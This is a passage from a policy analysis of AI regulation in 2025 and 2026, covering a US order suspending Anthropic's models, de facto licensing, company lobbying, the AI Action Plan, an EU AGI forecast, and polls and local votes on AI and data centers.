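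The government gave few public reasons. Officials appear to have worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported it. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defenses, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

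The government let a few vetted users resume using Mythos 5 on June 26. The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but made it available only to a small group of partners. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Timothy Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as evidence that officials had not simply singled out Anthropic. Commerce lifted its controls on June 30, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch.

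In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The center usually supports Democrats, but Transformer and HSF Kramer also doubted that the system was voluntary. In August Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to disclose details.

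"De facto licensing" is a fair description, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product on 90 minutes' notice is not really free to refuse a request. A company that will soon need approval for its next model also has good reason not to sue the people who approve it. Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court, and HSF Kramer thought other companies might also do better by cooperating.

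### Who gained and who lost

Anthropic lost the most at first. It could not sell its two best models for nearly three weeks, even though it had given the government an early look at them. If capture means that rules serve the leading firms, the June order was nearly the opposite of capture. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that proposals for AI rules rarely address the possibility that the regulator itself is the threat.

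OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 while its rival's best models were offline, but then had to delay GPT-5.6 for about 12 days. Neither company benefited much. The clearest beneficiaries were the officials who could now decide what two of the country's most valuable companies released, and the organizations those officials accepted as trusted partners.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that leading firms may still gain from such a system in the long run. The June order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify how long the partners' early access lasts. It directs officials to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. A bank with early access to Mythos can fix its software before criminals get a similar model, while a smaller bank may have to wait. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early,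 which is easier for those with Washington offices.

Secret rules also make favoritism hard to detect. When the administration issued the June order, it was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of the company's models. The Center for American Progress accepted that the order might have been legitimate, but noted that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's without explaining either decision.

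Foreign customers had no say in this. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access. In Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the government's willingness to cut foreign users off from the best models had undermined its own program to export American AI. Leaders at that month's G7 summit talked about "tech sovereignty," meaning less dependence on American companies.

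Chinese developers probably gained a little from the Fable shutdown. American officials can't hold back a release in China, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 a few weeks later. A foreign company that wants a model nobody can switch off has reason to choose one it can download and run itself, and many of the best such models are Chinese. But most customers who lost Fable could move to another American model the same day, and not many could have rebuilt their products in three weeks. Chinese companies also lost access to Fable and Mythos, so they couldn't train on the models' outputs. China could gain much more if holds became longer or more frequent.

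American developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, face a different problem. Anthropic could switch Fable off and on again, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A government that wants to control open-weight models therefore has to act before their release, and may refuse approval in doubtful cases. This gives some support to Ng's fear that licensing would hurt open models. Other rules would have little effect on these models. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents assumes a developer can see how people use its model, which isn't possible once they run it on their own computers.

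### What the companies backed

In October 2025, while he was still the White House's AI adviser, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of AI. Amodei replied a week later that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements.

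The reply is convincing on startups. Sacks's theory would also predict that Anthropic would lower its proposed revenue threshold to burden startups, but the company has raised it. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave about $100 million in annual revenue as one possible threshold, and by June 2026 the company was proposing $500 million.

Sacks could make a better argument that regulation would help Anthropic compete with its larger rivals. Anthropic already tests its models extensively and publishes the results, so a law requiring this might cost it less than it would cost Meta or xAI. Strict rules might also make customers trust a company known for caution. These advantages are a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the tests, though they don't prove that its fears are insincere.

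The records of OpenAI and Anthropic differ quite sharply:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| SB 53, 2025 | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments instead | Supported it |
| Mandatory federal evaluation, June 2026 | Supported it | Supported it |
| Government power to block a release, June 2026 | Opposed it | Supported it |

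Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. None of the bills discussed here was a full licensing bill, but SB 1047 came closest because it would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. If large companies wanted regulation to protect them from startups, it is strange that three of the largest fought the strictest bill. They may have judged that its liability rules would cost them more than they would gain from reduced competition.

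OpenAI's conduct also fits poorly with the simple story of regulatory capture. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. That was consistent with its view that only future systems should need a license. But by 2025, when Altman expected those systems within four years, he had dropped his support for licensing. OpenAI has supported strict rules more when they were distant than when they might soon have applied to it.

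Anthropic's record is more consistent, though not perfectly so. On the day the government blocked Anthropic's models, the company still supported a legal power to block releases, even though opposing it would have been more convenient. But later in 2026 it showed lawmakers a confidential bill that critics considered much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### A power to block releases

The proposals from 2026 differ mainly over whether anyone outside the company could stop a release:

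| Proposal | Who would test the model | Could the government block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, June 2 | National Security Agency and others, by agreement | No, on paper |
| OpenAI, June 2 | CAISI | No |
| Anthropic, June 10 | Independent evaluators or a government agency | Yes, under several possible designs |
| Senate talks, September | In dispute | Yes, though companies could appeal to a federal court |

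Under OpenAI's proposal, a company would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response, but could release the model anyway. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without waiting for the results. Khan objects that the evaluation would be weakest when officials were busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Her objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, since publishing a warning about a biological weapon does not prevent anyone from making one.

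Anthropic would let an agency act only in specific cases, such as when an evaluation was missing or had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to persuade a court first, or that an emergency order could lapse unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat models with similar abilities alike. These limits would have made the June shutdown much harder to justify without evidence.

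Stan, citing Reuters, reported that the Senate negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. They wanted to cover only the most advanced models, which at the time were those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Time is the hardest problem for all of these plans. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks, and Khan notes that four years later officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident. If a licensing agency also needed four years, and the median wait for transformative AI is two, the agency would have only a 25 percent chance of being ready in time. An export-control letter takes an afternoon, so people who expect powerful AI very soon may be tempted to accept licensing by letter, which is the kind most open to favoritism.

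Congress could avoid much of this by granting a temporary power first and setting the detailed tests later. Officials could hold back a model for, say, 30 days if they published their reasons and a court could review them. The Center for American Progress has proposed a similar combination of temporary restrictions, disclosure and judicial review. Such a law would apply to only a handful of companies and would cost startups almost nothing. A company in Anthropic's position would also get a detailed explanation, which the June 12 letter did not contain, and could challenge the published reasons in court.

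## How the argument reaches officials and voters

AI companies disagree about licensing, but they agreed on much else in their March 2025 submissions to the White House. Comparing these public submissions with the AI Action Plan, which officials published four months later, shows which requests the government took up and whether it accepted the companies' AI timelines.

### From the submissions to the Action Plan

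The right-hand column describes the plan's recommendations as they appear in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | What the July plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter environmental reviews | OpenAI, Anthropic | Adopted: new categorical exclusions for data centers |
| Federal land for data centers and power plants | Anthropic | Adopted |
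| National security testing in partnership with developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Adopted |
| Help for American AI companies selling to friendly countries | OpenAI | Adopted: a program for complete export packages |
| Much wider use of AI by federal employees | OpenAI, Anthropic | Adopted: access for everyone whose work could benefit |
| More intelligence on foreign AI projects | Anthropic | Adopted |
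| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Altered: agencies may limit some funding to states with burdensome rules |
| A law to expand power lines and gas pipelines | OpenAI | Altered: upgrades to existing lines, but no new law |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Altered: better enforcement and controls on parts of chipmaking machines |
| Studies of AI's effects on jobs and the tax base | Anthropic | Altered: jobs only |
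| Protection from liability | OpenAI, Google | Altered: a review of federal consumer protection cases that might burden AI |
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Ignored: no target |
| Tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees for data centers | OpenAI | Ignored |
| Priority orders for turbines and transformers | OpenAI | Ignored |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Ignored |
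| Easier visas for AI specialists | Google | Ignored |

The White House mostly adopted requests that agencies could carry out without a new law or much new money. The plan also left out some requests that the White House had not rejected. IAPP's *AI in every home*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the plan is only advisory and leaves out legislation. Congress had raised the tax credit for chip factories less than three weeks before the plan came out. In the speech that launched the plan, President Trump sided with the AI companies on copyright, which the plan doesn't mention.

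Officials also had their own priorities. Trump signed three executive orders that day, including the one on data center permits. Another barred agencies from buying "woke" AI. According to IAPP, only a few of the organizations that wrote in had treated this as a priority. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said the plan's most notable omission was immigration, since many respondents had stressed the need for foreign talent.

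Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's measures on permits, federal purchasing and testing, and said many of them reflected the company's submission. But it called for requiring developers to publish how they test their models. It also objected to the government's decision to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Anthropic had asked the government to block those sales, and officials had restricted them in April 2025 but reversed themselves in July, days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump.

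The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this race to the space race. It does not repeat the companies' dates or predict when very powerful AI will arrive, and it never mentions AGI. The closest it comes to a timeline is a warning that the most powerful systems might pose new security risks "in the near future."

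Their version of the race also differed from the companies'. They wrote that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. That claim is about market share and could be true even if nobody ever built AGI. They thought the main bottleneck was slow adoption by large organizations such as hospitals, and they warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage." That phrase fits poorly with Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027.

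So the claim that persuaded the White House, or that it already believed, was that the United States is in an AI race. Requests for faster permits fared just as well when they gave no date for advanced AI, and OpenAI's October submission, which praised the plan, gave none either.

### Whether the companies changed anyone's mind

A company doesn't need to persuade the government to do what it already wants to do. Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI in January 2025, before any company submitted comments. According to NITRD, officials requested comments on ways to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. By March, Platformer thought officials had made quite clear which ideas they would support. Anthropic's request for federal land wasn't new either, because President Biden had opened federal sites to data centers in January.

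OpenAI put a quotation from Trump's order at the top of its submission and quoted Vice President JD Vance in the opening paragraph. The two documents probably agree partly because companies chose arguments they expected officials to like.

A company that makes many requests will also see some of them adopted even if it has no influence. If officials would have adopted 40 percent of all plausible ideas about AI, whoever proposed them, a company that made 20 requests would get about eight and could announce that the government had listened. Its influence would be evident only if officials adopted its ideas more often than similar ones from people without lobbyists.

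Some evidence suggests that businesses' ideas did better than individuals'. IFP counted 9,313 individuals among the 10,068 respondents, and according to IAPP nearly all of them worried about copyright, which the plan did not address. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to compare the topics in the responses with those in the plan. They found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, while individuals had written more about how AI would affect people's lives. But the same pattern would have appeared if the administration had agreed with business from the start.

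The individuals who responded weren't a fair sample of the public, either. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) calls the responses a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, but the respondents weren't chosen at random, and people who write to the government about AI tend to have strong views. The paper's more useful finding is that frontier labs and internet platforms mostly argued for speed, whereas older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Anthropic was one of very few companies to argue for safety. Officials who wanted to please the industry would therefore still have had to choose between these positions.

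The AI Safety Institute is the best candidate for a case of real influence on officials. In March 2025 Platformer described it as "currently being gutted." Anthropic asked the government to preserve it, and OpenAI suggested redesigning it. By July the Commerce Department had renamed the institute and the White House had given it a leading role in testing frontier models. The government had changed direction, so prior agreement with the companies doesn't explain the decision well. But Just Security shows that other groups, including the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had also asked the government to keep the institute.

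The H20 reversal suggests Nvidia's influence at least as strongly, because it came so soon after Huang met with the president. But officials also described the sales as part of a trade deal with China, so Nvidia's influence may not have been the only cause.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

In Europe, unlike in the American comparison, there is a record of whose forecasts an official relied on. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, said in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (May 20, 2025) that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added.

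Negotiators had committed about 90 percent of the 2021–2027 budget from the start, and she concluded only that the next one should leave more room for surprises, including floods and heat waves as well as AI.

She had been more careful three months earlier. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris, she said only that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. In May she said "we" instead of "some".

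Critics asked what the forecast was based on. After a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman (The National, 2025). On November 10, 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published an open letter asking her to withdraw the claim. According to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), the 73 signatories came from Europe, the UK and North America. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who both signed the letter, wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that it had more than 200 signatories a week later.

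The signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate." They described the executives' remarks as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology," according to the text reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They wanted the Commission to seek impartial scientific evidence and check companies' claims about their products.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. This was a retreat from "we expect this," which is a forecast rather than a scenario. But the spokesperson had a point about the wording, because AI can approach human reasoning without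 matching every human ability.

The remark about older forecasts was also fair. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. Researchers had moved their forecast 13 years earlier, but it was still about two decades after 2026.

The "next year" in von der Leyen's forecast is almost over, and the forecast has held up better than her critics expected. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can handle has grown more than twentyfold since March 2025. In mathematics, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. AI's abilities are still uneven, and it hasn't replaced most workers. But "approach human reasoning" reasonably describes what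 happened, and if anything understates the progress in mathematics. The scientists seem to have been wrong to call the forecast "inaccurate" in their letter.

Their complaint about her sources still holds. All three men run companies that benefit when governments expect powerful AI soon, and a correct forecast doesn't show that von der Leyen had good reasons for believing it. She could have relied instead on METR, which published its first estimate of the trend in March 2025, two months before the speech, or on an international panel of scientists, which had reported to governments on AI's abilities and risks that January. Citing them would have made the forecast more cautious and harder to dismiss.

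### Gigafactories and the EU budget

Shrishak and Birhane argue that speculation of this kind costs taxpayers money. The largest sums are for AI gigafactories, very large computing centers where European companies could train frontier models. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion (also described on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website). Private investors were to supply about three quarters of the total. The gigafactories' share was €20 billion, and by September companies had submitted proposals worth €230 billion, according to ChemXplore's *Keynote by President von der Leyen*. In November 2026 the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that she now planned seven gigafactories, for about €30 billion.

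Her May forecast can't have caused a program she had announced in February, but similar forecasts may have contributed to it. Shrishak and Birhane quote the AI Continent plan of April 2025, in which the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence." The idea that AGI is approaching therefore entered official EU policy, while American officials left it out of theirs.

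Shrishak and Birhane's other examples of costs are less convincing. The Commission expects its own AI tool for staff to cost about €7 million over three years, which is tiny for an institution its size. They also cite the nearly €200 million the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services from 2020 to 2024, but much of that period came before ChatGPT. Their warning about electricity is more serious. The EU wants to triple its data center capacity within five to seven years, and data centers already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

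A forecast for 2026 was also a strange basis for the spending. *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* proposes €2 trillion for a budget that starts in 2028. If the forecast is right, gigafactories that open around then will be too late to affect who first builds AI that approaches human reasoning, though Europe could still use them to run such AI or develop later models. If the aim is to rely less on American companies, the case for gigafactories doesn't depend on when such AI arrives.

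Von der Leyen's use of the forecast was sounder than the forecast itself. If nobody knows whether AI will transform the economy in two years or 20, it makes sense to leave part of a seven-year budget uncommitted, whether or not the executives were right.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies spend more on lobbying than they used to, though still not very much. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to a little over $3 million over the same years. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

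OpenAI's lobbying spending in 2025 was about 0.002 percent of the $140 billion that its requested tax credit could have been worth. A company that spends little on lobbying may still have considerable influence, because the disclosures leave out state lobbying, most advertising and much of what executives say to officials in person. In March 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the Trump administration "incredibly accessible," according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

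The companies and their investors have put far more money into elections. In August 2025 a group of them launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. It supports a single national framework for AI and opposes separate state laws. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Meta set up its own committees for state races, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million.

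Public First, on the other side, supports AI safeguards and defends the states' power to pass them. Its leaders are Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February 2026, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised in 2025. Leading AI companies or their executives fund both sides, so the dispute isn't simply between industry and its critics.

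Election results are a poor guide to whether this money changed anyone's mind about AI. Republicans had led the attempts to override state laws and lost the House in November 2026, but voters had many other reasons for their choice. The advertisements also often avoided AI. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. The group attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. A voter could have turned against Bores for that reason while supporting his AI law.

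Leading the Future's spending may work mainly as a warning to other legislators about what happens to colleagues who sponsor AI bills. If so, it hasn't worked very well in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws before the group existed, and the bills House members proposed in November 2026 would let states keep stronger rules.

### What polls can say about the race

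In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21 percent said too far. The question didn't mention China or a date for AGI, so the results don't show how people respond to either.

Commissioned polls address the argument more directly, but their sponsors usually have a view on it. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, paid for a survey of 1,040 Americans. Half wanted the United States to use its lead, through safety restrictions and tough testing, to stop any country from building very powerful AI. Only 23 percent wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. On another question, 75 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach"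 to being first.

The second question was loaded because it described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which almost anyone would favor, and omitted what the United States might lose by coming second. The 50 percent figure is more informative because it comes from a question that gave a decisive advantage over China as the reason to go fast.

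Gallup's survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project is more persuasive. The project, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, wants the United States to beat China in technology, so it had little reason to look for public support for going slowly. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, and 9 percent chose speed.

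Even with a well-written choice, a researcher could measure the effect of the race argument only by showing it to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves' answers. If 70 percent of those who read about China supported rules, compared with 80 percent of the others, the argument would have lowered support by ten points, but a large majority would still support them. Answers might also change after months of advertising, or if a Chinese company released the world's best model.

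In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts of when AI would transform work changed the policy views of 2,440 American adults. One group read that experts expected this by 2026, another by 2030 and a third by 2060, while a control group read no forecast. The forecasts made no significant difference to support for policies such as retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income.

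This is a problem for advocates of either subsidies or licensing who hope that a short timeline will persuade the public by itself. But the participants read only a short text, and many may not have believed it. The policies also concerned job losses rather than power lines or a race with China. And people had seen much less of what AI could do in early 2024, so the same forecast might affect them more now.

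### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organization Capital B, which reported that opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes are better evidence than a poll in one respect, because the voters had to live with the result. Companies had promised jobs, tax revenue and payment for grid upgrades, and the president had spent more than a year calling AI a race the country had to win. In nearly all of these places, most voters still wanted limits on data centers.

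The votes can't show what people think elsewhere in the United States, which has more than 19,000 cities and towns. A measure usually reaches the ballot where residents have already organized against a project or where local officials expect trouble, and places that welcome data centers have little reason to hold a vote.

The results also don't mean that voters rejected the race with China. Someone can want the United States to win and still prefer the data center to be in another county. The ballots didn't cover state AI laws or licensing, so the results provide almost no evidence about support for regulating the models themselves.

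They also can't show whether a better offer would have worked. A town that voted against a data center because residents feared higher bills might accept one that had its own power supply and lowered those bills.
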